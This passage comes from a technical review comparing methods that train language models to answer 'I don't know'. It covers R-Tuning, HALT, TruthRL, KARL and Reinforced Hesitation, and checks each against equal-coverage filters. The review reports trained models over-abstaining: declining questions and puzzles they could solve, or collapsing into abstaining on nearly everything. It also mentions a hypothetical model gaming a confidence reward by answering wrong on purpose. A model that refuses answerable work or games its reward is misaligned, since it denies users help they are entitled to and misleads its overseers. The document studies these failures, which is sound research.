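R-Tuning removed more than four-fifths of Qwen's wrong answers and more than half of its right ones, raising attempted-answer accuracy from 27% to 46%. Filtering alone could explain this rise. The starting model answered 22.7% of all questions correctly and the trained model attempts only 21.1%, so a perfect filter on the starting model's answers could have reached 100% accuracy at that attempt rate. The answers themselves may also have improved, but the rise in accuracy doesn't establish that. The trained model still gives slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so it would score higher on right minus wrong if it never answered.

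The Llama result is stranger because the model stopped answering about a third of the questions, yet its attempted-answer accuracy did not rise. On CRAG, the benchmark it trained on, that accuracy fell from 47% to 40%. Someone comparing only the first and last rows for Llama might conclude that it abstains at random.

The row for ordinary fine-tuning suggests another explanation. Training on reference answers alone cut Llama's overall accuracy from 32.1% to 24.8%, even though the fine-tuned model attempts every question. R-Tuning trains on many of the same reference answers, including some that the model almost never produces on its own, so it probably made Llama's answers worse too. Accuracy on attempted questions was 37.3% after R-Tuning, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama may well have learned to withhold its worse answers while its answers in general got worse, and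 the two effects almost exactly canceled out.

A before-and-after test can't separate the effect of learning to abstain from the effect of this extra practice at answering, which can help or harm. The practice helped the untuned models in the R-Tuning study a great deal and harmed Llama3.1 here. It helped again when Wei and colleagues supplied the models with retrieved documents. Ordinary fine-tuning, which includes no abstentions, raised Llama's overall accuracy from 37.7% to 41.1%, and R-Tuning raised it to 40.1%. The R-Tuning gain therefore doesn't by itself show that abstention training improves answers.

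The same baseline performed very poorly outside factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model solved 83%, while the R-Tuned model solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused a large drop, to 16.3%, so the abstention labels don't explain all of the damage. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, they mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions.

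Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, re-tested R-Tuning on models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. When all the documents are irrelevant, such models often decline questions they could have answered from memory, even without abstention training. R-Tuning made this over-abstention worse. An alternative method reduced it; this method put both useful and irrelevant documents into the training examples and made "I don't know" the target only when neither the model nor the documents contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that better abstention did not necessarily bring higher overall accuracy, which they attribute to changes in how well the models resist misleading documents and how closely they follow useful ones.

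### Withholding part of an answer

All these methods either give an answer or withhold it completely, which is wasteful when a long answer is mostly right. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) trains a model to leave out only the doubtful parts. Its training data come from the starting model's own responses:

1. Show the starting model four worked examples and have it respond to a training prompt.
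2. Split the response into fragments, such as single facts, reasoning steps or lines of code.
3. Have a larger model, Llama3-405B, check the fragments against a reference.
4. In a biography, where the facts are independent, delete the false ones. In mathematics, medicine and code, where later steps depend on earlier ones, cut everything from the first error onward and write "Unsure from here".
5. Fine-tune on what remains.

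A developer can adjust how cautious the model is by sampling several responses to each prompt and choosing which one to build the target from. Choosing a poorer response makes the model more cautious, and choosing a better one makes it less so. HALT reports two measures. Correctness is the share of fragments given that are right, which is similar to attempted-answer accuracy. Completeness is the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs.

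In the most cautious setting, a single Llama3-70B model trained with HALT on all four kinds of task reached 87% correctness, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning on the reference responses. Its completeness was 25%, about half that of the standard model. These averages imply that for every 100 fragments needed, the standard model writes roughly 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones, while the HALT model writes 25 correct and 4 wrong. A perfect filter on the standard model's output would remove all the errors and keep all 47 correct fragments, so correctness could rise this much without the answers themselves getting any better.

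*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* also includes a control that cuts a random number of fragments from the end of each training response to match HALT's average length. The next table compares Llama3-70B models trained separately on each task. The scores are F1, an average of correctness and completeness that is high only when both are high.

| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
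|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Random cuts | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Whole-answer abstention (Cheng and colleagues' method) | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT has a clear advantage only on biographies. In medicine, random cutting does just as well. This may be partly because the scoring counts every fragment after the first error as wrong. Errors are therefore concentrated at the end of a response, and shortening it removes many of them even without information about what the model knows. Whole-answer abstention does worst on code, where a program can fail because of one line and the method cannot keep the rest.

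Another version of HALT comes close to testing whether the answers themselves improved. It trains the model to write out the doubtful part of a response in mathematics, medicine or code and mark it as uncertain, rather than leave it out. Correctness among the unmarked fragments rose about as much as with ordinary HALT. When all fragments were counted regardless of marks, the responses were about as good as those of a model fine-tuned on full responses with no uncertainty marks. Nearly all of the gain in this version therefore came from identifying which fragments were doubtful.

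## Reinforcement-learning experiments

With reinforcement learning, a researcher can run a controlled comparison by changing only the reward for "I don't know" and keeping the model, data and algorithm the same.

### TruthRL and its accuracy-only control

Wei and colleagues ran this control with an accuracy-only version that scores abstentions −1, the same as errors, while TruthRL scores them 0. They trained both versions on CRAG, and the table shows average results over CRAG and three other question sets. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

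| Model and setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Attempted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, from memory | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 37.7% |
| | Accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 36.7% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 51.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| | Accuracy only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99.2% | 28.8% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.5% | 59.0% |
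| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 91.8% | 41.1% |
| | Accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 63.2% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 85.1% | 45.4% |
| | Accuracy only | 47.9% | 50.1% | 98.0% | 48.9% |
| | TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 52.2% | 72.0% |

After TruthRL training, Llama answering from memory gave about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. A filter that withheld some of the starting model's answers, while attempting the same share of questions, could have reached at most 62% accuracy on the answers it kept, and only if almost all the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL reached 60%, so some answers probably improved. Qwen lost more of its right answers, about a sixth, and filtering alone could explain its result.

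With retrieved documents, Llama's overall accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Filtering can't add right answers, but the starting model may have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. Those abstentions can't account for the whole gain on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Llama gained 8.8 points there after originally abstaining on only 4.4% of the questions, so some answers must have changed from wrong to right.

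But training for accuracy alone raised Llama's overall accuracy even more, to 52.2%. The improvement therefore did not require learning to abstain and more likely came from practice at using the documents. When answering from memory, the model trained for accuracy alone gained much less, and most of that gain could come from attempting questions that the starting model had declined.

The gap between 52.2% and 44.4% does not show that abstention training destroyed knowledge, because TruthRL withholds more than a third of its answers and some of those may be right. Its results look much like what the control would produce with a decent filter for wrong answers. TruthRL gives 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the control and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. If the two models' answers were otherwise the same, 79% of the withheld answers would be wrong, against 48% of all the control's answers.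 Only a comparison at matched coverage can show whether a real filter on the control would do as well.

The difference is largest on hard questions. On the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama given documents abstained 84.5% of the time after TruthRL training, while the version trained only for accuracy was wrong nearly every time.

Results differed on questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" Llama's right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from changed answers. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 100 such questions, and Wei and colleagues don't report the accuracy-only control for them.

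Several variations help explain where the gains come from:

- **A different reward for abstaining.** On CRAG with documents, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 gave Llama a coverage of 85%, 76% and 66%, with 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5% of questions answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw hardly any change in coverage when they varied this reward, so the reward is not a dependable dial.
- **Labels from before training.** Adding a bonus for abstaining on questions that the starting model had failed 256 times out of 256 lowered right minus wrong from 25.6 to 23.2 points. The likely reason is that the labels went out of date as the model learned.
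- **Preference training on fixed pairs.** One round left Llama with 51.1% wrong answers. Three rounds, with new pairs each time, brought that down to 31.7% and matched TruthRL's share of right answers, but a fourth round raised errors to 42.8%.
- **A larger model.** Llama3.3-70B went from 50.7% right and 28.6% wrong to 50.9% and 21.0%. It made fewer errors but gained almost no right answers.

### Raising the penalty for errors

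TruthRL's penalty of 1 point is mild. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Penalties of 10 and 20 correspond to confidence thresholds of 91% and 95%. The model trained with zero penalty is again an accuracy-only control.

The table shows Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each model attempted 2,538 problems 16 times.

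| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Attempted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removes nearly half of the errors and loses less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes 2.5 more wrong answers but loses 19 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

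Mohamadi and colleagues also checked how the zero-penalty model, which was otherwise trained the same way, did on the problems that each of the other models mostly declined. It solved 88.5% of all problems but only 33.6% of those that the penalty-1 model mostly declined, so the penalty-1 model abstained largely on problems that the zero-penalty model got wrong. The penalty-10 model abstained less selectively, since the zero-penalty model solved 75.2% of the problems it mostly declined.

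These figures allow a rough test of whether the answers themselves improved. Removing the zero-penalty model's answers to the 154 problems that the penalty-1 model mostly declined leaves about 86.4% right and 7.5% wrong. The penalty-1 model did slightly better, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong. But the scoring counts badly formatted answers as wrong, and those fell from 1.6% to 0.2%, so selective answering and better formatting are enough to explain the whole result.

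Choosing which questions to decline was harder in medicine. Qwen3-1.7B, trained with no penalty on MedMCQA's multiple-choice exam questions, got 50.1% right. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 raised accuracy on attempted questions to 59.3%, 75.5% and 87.0%, but the share of questions attempted fell to 54%, 21% and 7%. On the questions that the penalty-1 model declined, the zero-penalty model scored 37.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The same trade-off appeared on longer clinical questions from MedQA, which the model hadn't trained on.

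Models separated easy from hard items most clearly on logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 84% of the puzzles and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. Models trained with penalties between 1 and 10 declined roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

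Puzzles were difficult partly because they took long responses to solve. The set-up cut responses off at 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) and penalized any response it cut off. Before training, the model overran this limit on about 90% of hard puzzles. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues read, the model's stated reason was effort or time, such as the puzzle taking too long. On one puzzle that the zero-penalty model solved every time, the penalty-10 model started the same line of reasoning, found the same contradiction, and gave up before drawing the conclusion. It abstained on 72% of its attempts at that puzzle.

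The penalty-1 model could still solve many of the puzzles it had declined. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave it each declined puzzle again, up to 64 times in all, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The zero-penalty model reached about 88% by majority vote over repeated attempts. On MATH, re-asking did slightly worse than majority voting, at 90.3% compared with 91.1%.

They also tried training one model to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

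### The slide into silence

The puzzle model abstained on every puzzle when trained with a penalty of 20, and the medical model abstained on 99.6% of questions when trained with a penalty of 10, but probably for different reasons. With a penalty of 10, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. No version of the medical model was ever that accurate, so abstaining on everything was close to its best policy. On the puzzles, a better policy was available, but training did not find it. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it attempted, and under a penalty of 20 it would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, compared with zero for a model that always abstains.

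Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that TruthRL's milder reward can fail in the same way. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions. Under the accuracy-only reward, correct answers increased steadily. Under TruthRL's reward, abstentions rose sharply in the first steps and correct answers declined. With the smallest batch size (64), the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then has the same score, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and training stops.

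They traced the slide to the mix of responses early in training. Training changes the likelihood of abstaining only through groups that contain both abstentions and other responses. Because the model was weak on these questions, most of those groups contained only abstentions and wrong answers. An abstention always scores above average in such a group, so the model receives many updates toward abstaining before it can learn the answers.

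The grader can produce the same imbalance. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed rules, Llama answered no questions correctly, got 3.6% wrong and abstained on the rest. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which would make nearly every question seem beyond the model's ability.

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent a model from moving this far from its starting point. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it doesn't. In plain steps:

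1. Let P be the probability that the model attempts a question. The effect of the reward on that choice is proportional to P(1 − P), because a model that almost always makes the same choice rarely samples the alternative. The factor is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.001 when P is 0.1%.
2. If answering everything would lose points on average, training lowers P. The same weights govern the choice for many questions, so P also falls on questions that the model knows.
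3. The KL penalty pulls P back toward its original value, but its pull is proportional to the same factor, multiplied by how far the log-odds of answering have moved. As P approaches zero, the log-odds move slowly while the factor shrinks in proportion to P, so the pull fades too.
4. Near total abstention, both forces are close to zero and the model hardly moves in either direction.

The KL penalty also has an upper limit. For a starting model that abstains 12% of the time, never answering gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At a typical penalty strength of 0.001, this lowers the reward by about 0.002 points. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

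All of this depends on step 2. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own setting for whether to answer, the model would instead end up close to the correct threshold.

The experiments tested the argument on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of trivia questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting one fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When made to answer anyway, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from only the difficult questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which showed that training on the difficult questions had made the model stop attempting the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward's gradient (the direction and size of the update it produces) measured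 zero and the KL penalty's was below 10⁻⁹, while the reward's gradient in the control was 108.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. The puzzle model with a penalty of 10 also collapsed and recovered, but in less time. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 and on only 10% by step 300. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but a developer who stops training early would miss the recovery.

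The live test was somewhat artificial because the model chose between answering and refusing with a single opening token. Nobody has run it with freely worded refusals. Still, the theory helps reconcile TruthRL's success with KARL's failures. Collapse requires that answering every question lose points. Llama starts with 5.3 points more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with documents, but 16.6 points fewer on NaturalQuestions from memory.

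GRPO causes another problem at low coverage because it divides each response's score by the standard deviation of scores in its group. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. The size of the penalty therefore cancels out, and the confidence threshold for answering reverts to 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this division.

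### How well the repairs work

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of responses to the same question. Abstentions get −1, the same as errors, if at least one response in the group is right, and +1 if none is. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for all questions. The table gives the results on NaturalQuestions.

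| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| | Accuracy only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| | TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| | Accuracy only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| | TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
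| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL avoids the slide and keeps more right answers than TruthRL's reward on both models, but whether it is better overall depends on the score. Gao and colleagues use a score that gives less credit to a model that rarely answers, and KARL scores higher on it for both models on these questions. By right answers minus wrong ones, KARL scores higher for Llama but lower for Qwen, which makes errors almost five times as often as under TruthRL's reward. In a group of eight with a single right answer, KARL's rule penalizes an error no more than an abstention, so the model has no reason to stop guessing on a question it usually gets wrong.

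The two-stage schedule matters. Without the accuracy reward in the first stage, Llama got 36.0% right, little better than with TruthRL's reward. When the first stage used only the accuracy reward, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward in the second stage.

Abstention also spread to reasoning problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama trained with TruthRL's reward abstained 28.1% of the time, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. When trained with KARL, it answered 62.5% correctly.

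*TIAR* keeps the three-valued reward and adjusts the advantages of abstentions afterwards. Once GRPO has compared the responses in a group, the method adds 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage, where p is the share of attempted answers that were right. This is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded. Changing the reward directly would also shift the group average and weaken the signal from rare right answers, and in a trial it lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

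The gains are hard to tell from noise. On AbstentionBench, which mostly covers questions with false premises or missing details rather than gaps in the model's knowledge, the adjusted version of Llama chose better when to abstain on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6% against TruthRL's 72.7%. Each figure comes from one run of 20 steps. Applying 30% of the adjustment did worse on most measures than applying none or half, which suggests that the differences between runs are larger than the differences between methods. The adjustment also strengthens the push toward abstaining in groups with no right answers, which Gao and colleagues blame for the slide. Training for 20 steps on 656 questions may be too short to reveal any harm.

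*UCPO* (2026) is designed to counter both too little and too much abstention. A strong model's right answers raise the group average, so abstentions score poorly by comparison even where the model still makes errors, while a weak model can use abstention as a shortcut to reward. The method therefore scores abstentions separately from the group average, keeping some encouragement to abstain for strong models and limiting it for weak ones.

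A more radical fix is to remove the option to abstain during training. In Che and colleagues' version, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It receives α if the answer is right, plus 1 − (y − c)² whether or not it is right, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is highest on average when c equals the true probability that the answer is right. After deployment, the system releases only answers whose confidence meets a separate threshold.

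The weight α must be above 1. If it were zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.79 points by reporting 30% confidence, but it could get a full point by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%. With α set at 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% during training, and its coverage rose from 47% to about 80%. In this experiment, the confidence came from a simple readout of the model's internal activity rather than from a statement in words.

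Withholding answers based on a model's stated confidence has worked less well than training it to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their MATH models with one trained for both correctness and accurate verbal confidence. With a penalty of 1, applying a confidence threshold to that model gave almost the same result as Reinforced Hesitation. With a penalty of 10, the threshold released right answers to 42.7% of questions and wrong answers to 2.6%, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the model trained to abstain. The stated confidences were coarse, and thresholds of 67% and 83% released practically the same answers. The confidence-based method therefore avoids collapse, but its value at high penalties depends on how fine-grained the model's stated confidences are.

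### Models that never try abstaining

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces occasionally. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit with Granite-3.3-2B. On MedMCQA, where "I don't know" was a listed option, the model's abstention rate rose from 0% when abstaining earned −0.5 to 78% at 0 and 100% at +0.3. The larger Qwen3-4B was less sensitive to the reward. At +0.3, it still answered 48% of questions correctly, down from 65.4% before training, while its errors fell from 27.3% to 10.3%.

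On open-ended MATH problems, Granite abstained in 0.03% of its responses before training. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the model never learned to abstain.

A supervised warm-up can teach a model to abstain when reinforcement learning alone does not. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model answered 35% of MATH problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, which is true relative to the starting model. Compared with reinforcement learning without the warm-up, right answers fell by 31 points and errors by 8, and accuracy on attempted answers fell from 66% to 57%.

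Choosing the warm-up questions by whether the model had missed them, as R-Tuning does, worked even worse on MATH, where the model answered 21.3% of questions correctly and 33.7% incorrectly. On MedMCQA, the resulting model abstained only 4–8% of the time regardless of the reward. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the losses on MATH are far too large to be due to chance.

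## Comparisons at equal coverage: better answers or better filtering

TruthRL's results look much like those of a model trained only for accuracy, with a decent filter removing its doubtful answers. To test directly whether abstention training acts like such a filter, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain, counted how many test questions each one answered, and had a separate program pick the same number of answers from a model without abstention training.

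### Strong and weak filters

The experiments used three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) and three sets of short factual questions (NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects). In each of the nine pairings of model and question set, every method started from the same model and used the same training questions (5,000 for PopQA and 10,000 for the others).

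Zhang and colleagues tried four filters on the starting models. The last column below gives G_dis, the share of withheld answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine pairings at TruthRL's coverage. The figures for the random filter and the probe are calculated from the published error rates.

| Filter | How it scores an answer | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random | It gives every answer the same chance. | about 55% |
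| Log-probability | It averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. | 59.5% |
| P(True) | It shows the model its own answer and measures how strongly the model favors "True" over "False". | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | It samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. | 84.6% |
| Probe | A simple classifier, fitted on graded answers, predicts correctness from the model's internal activity. | about 85% |
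| TruthRL's own abstentions | – | 84.3% |

Log-probability does barely better than chance. A likely cause is that the models reason in writing before they answer, and once the reasoning has reached an answer, right or wrong, the final words are very probable. Semantic entropy and the probe do about as well as TruthRL, so a comparison with log-probability alone would have made TruthRL look far better at recognizing its own errors.

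Semantic entropy needs ten extra responses per question, while TruthRL needs none. The probe adds almost no computation once fitted, but fitting it takes graded answers.

### Two methods that lose to a filter

The next table gives the average risk over the nine pairings. Each row has its own coverage, so the relevant comparison is within a row.

| Abstention training | Average coverage | Abstention-trained model | Starting model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
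|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 28.98% | 23.61% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 31.96% | 24.63% | 22.55% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 26.93% | 31.29% | 26.04% |

R-Tuning has a higher risk than the filtered starting model in all nine pairings. For Llama on NaturalQuestions, 42.9% of R-Tuning's answers are wrong, compared with 32.1% of the filtered model's. Comparing R-Tuning only with a starting model that answers everything would have hidden this, because R-Tuning makes fewer errors per answer than that model.

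Zhang and colleagues don't split R-Tuning's risk into answering and distinguishing ability, so the cause is uncertain. They used the main version of the method and counted "unsure" replies as abstentions. That version trains the model on reference answers even for questions it had missed, which may have harmed its other answers. The target texts also give the answer without reasoning, while the starting models reason first, so R-Tuning may have lost the benefit of that reasoning.

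UCPO, the reinforcement-learning method that scores abstentions separately from the group average, does worse than the filter in eight of nine pairings. Its worst result is on PopQA with Qwen3-8B, where it answers 41% of the questions and gets 72% of those wrong, compared with 52% for the filter at the same coverage.

### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

TruthRL beats the semantic-entropy filter in eight of nine pairings, and its risk is 4.4 points lower on average. Because coverage is equal, the decomposition formula can divide this advantage exactly between better answers and better filtering. TruthRL's answering gain, G_ans, is positive in every pairing and averages 5.07 points, so better answers account for more than the whole advantage. Its distinguishing ability is slightly lower than the filter's, at 84.29% against 84.64%, which raises its risk by about 0.7 points on average.

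The exception is Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where the risk is 31.5% for TruthRL and 28.5% for the filter. TruthRL answers only a fifth of these questions, so it abstains four times for every answer. At this coverage, if the filter's abstentions are right one percentage point more often, it makes four fewer errors per 100 answers. TruthRL's distinguishing ability is 1.04 points lower, which raises its risk by about 4.1 points, and its answering gain of 1.2 points is too small to offset this. Although distinguishing ability differs by only a third of a point on average, individual differences can be large enough to matter at low coverage.

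The split can count some good selection as better answering, as in the earlier coin-toss example. The averages may therefore somewhat understate how well TruthRL selects which questions to answer and overstate how much its answers improved.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

A better test, which doesn't need the split, is to compare TruthRL with a control from Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same starting models for accuracy alone and then filtered their answers. If learning to abstain makes a model answer better, TruthRL should still have a lower total risk than this control.

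With a probe as the filter, the accuracy-trained control has an average risk of 26.04%, compared with 26.93% for TruthRL. With semantic entropy as the filter, the control's average risk is 27.39%. TruthRL thus performs about as well as accuracy training followed by a good filter. The simplest explanation is that its better answers come from practice at answering.

The sizes of the gains fit this explanation. Accuracy training raised the share of all questions answered correctly by 2.4 to 5.9 points, depending on the pairing. TruthRL's answering gain works out to an average of 2.8 net corrected answers per 100 questions. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because TruthRL's covers only the questions it still answers, but they don't suggest that learning to abstain improves answers further.

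The control's small lead over TruthRL is less certain. Zhang and colleagues also trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. Across all three rewards, the control with a probe has lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averages 1.5 points lower over all 27. That lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the control's risk is 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, its risk is 0.3 points higher.

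Accuracy training often weakens the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama, so the choice of filter matters. Llama's log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy all became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. One plausible reason is that the training makes the model settle on one answer even when it is wrong, so its repeated samples disagree less.

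In some cases, the damage to filtering outweighs the benefit of better answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, at 14.7% coverage, accuracy training raised the risk from 19.8% to 36.9% with semantic entropy as the filter. With a probe, the risk fell from 28.2% to 23.8%. The probe is less affected because the researchers refit it on the trained model's internal activity, so it can adapt to whatever the training changed. Accuracy training lowered risk in every comparison that used a probe. Including those that used semantic entropy, it lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average.

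One result leaves open the possibility that learning to abstain helps. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers of the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B and used it to withhold more of them. On TriviaQA, this system performed about the same as the control. On NaturalQuestions and PopQA, it sometimes had lower risk than the control when both answered few questions, but the control did better near TruthRL's normal coverage. TruthRL's abstentions and the probe may therefore catch partly different errors. This was a side test on a single model, so the result needs further study before anyone relies on it.

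### Prompts, invalid outputs and noise

In these comparisons, the prompt for TruthRL and UCPO allowed them to say "I don't know", while the prompt for the starting models and the accuracy-trained models asked only for an answer. Some of the changed answers behind TruthRL's G_ans could therefore come from the prompt. Running the starting models with the abstention prompt would show how many, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run. The difference in prompts also affects the comparison between TruthRL and the accuracy-trained control, in an unknown direction.

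The comparison also excludes every question on which any of the methods produced an unusable output, such as a badly formatted or endlessly repeating response. Most of these failures came from the starting models, and excluding them makes those models look better than they would in use. So a user would probably gain more from either kind of training than the tables suggest. Because of the exclusion, better formatting can't explain TruthRL's answering gain, though it might explain the gains in the original R-Tuning study and on the MATH problems in Mohamadi and colleagues' work.

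Grading errors are unlikely to explain the result. On 300 outputs that people also graded, the automatic grader agreed with them 91% of the time. It rejected 25 correct answers and accepted one wrong one. These rejections were split almost evenly among the starting models (8), the accuracy-trained models (9) and TruthRL (8), so they raise the measured risk of all three by a similar amount.

Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Llama trained with TruthRL had a risk of 27.9% on PopQA when abstentions earned a reward of 0 and 38.8% when they earned +0.5, although its coverage was nearly the same (43% and 46%). If changing one training setting can move a result by 11 points, an average lead of one point means little. TruthRL's lead of more than four points over the filtered starting models is more reliable, because it recurs in most pairings and with all three rewards. The filtered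 starting models' lead over R-Tuning is also more reliable, because it holds without exception.

### A learned selector on a larger model

Zhang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Terven and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-14B to compare reinforcement learning with a learned selector, a second copy of the model trained to predict from the question and answer alone whether an answer is correct. They trained the selector on the original model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with four answers per question.

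The table averages results over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. The score is the average per question under Terven and colleagues' threshold-based scoring rule. NQ-Open is a version of NaturalQuestions.

| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
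| Recalibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. Both judged the same answers from the same unchanged model, so the whole improvement comes from better filtering. However, the rise in average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% is a little misleading, because the P(True) filter released only two of 2,000 answers at the 85% threshold, which pulls its average down.

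At the 65% threshold, the filter and the selector have nearly equal coverage. The filter released 40.2% of answers with a risk of 23.0%. The selector had a risk of 16.2% at a coverage of about 41%, as implied by its score. The selector therefore reduced risk without lowering coverage. Extra labelled data alone doesn't explain this gain, because coverage and risk hardly changed when Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to rescale the original P(True) score. The selector must have learned to use information that the original score missed.

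Reinforcement learning produced no clear result. Terven and colleagues trained four versions, three times each. The versions differed in how many responses they compared at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. In all three planned comparisons, the effect was within the margin of error, and its direction changed from run to run.

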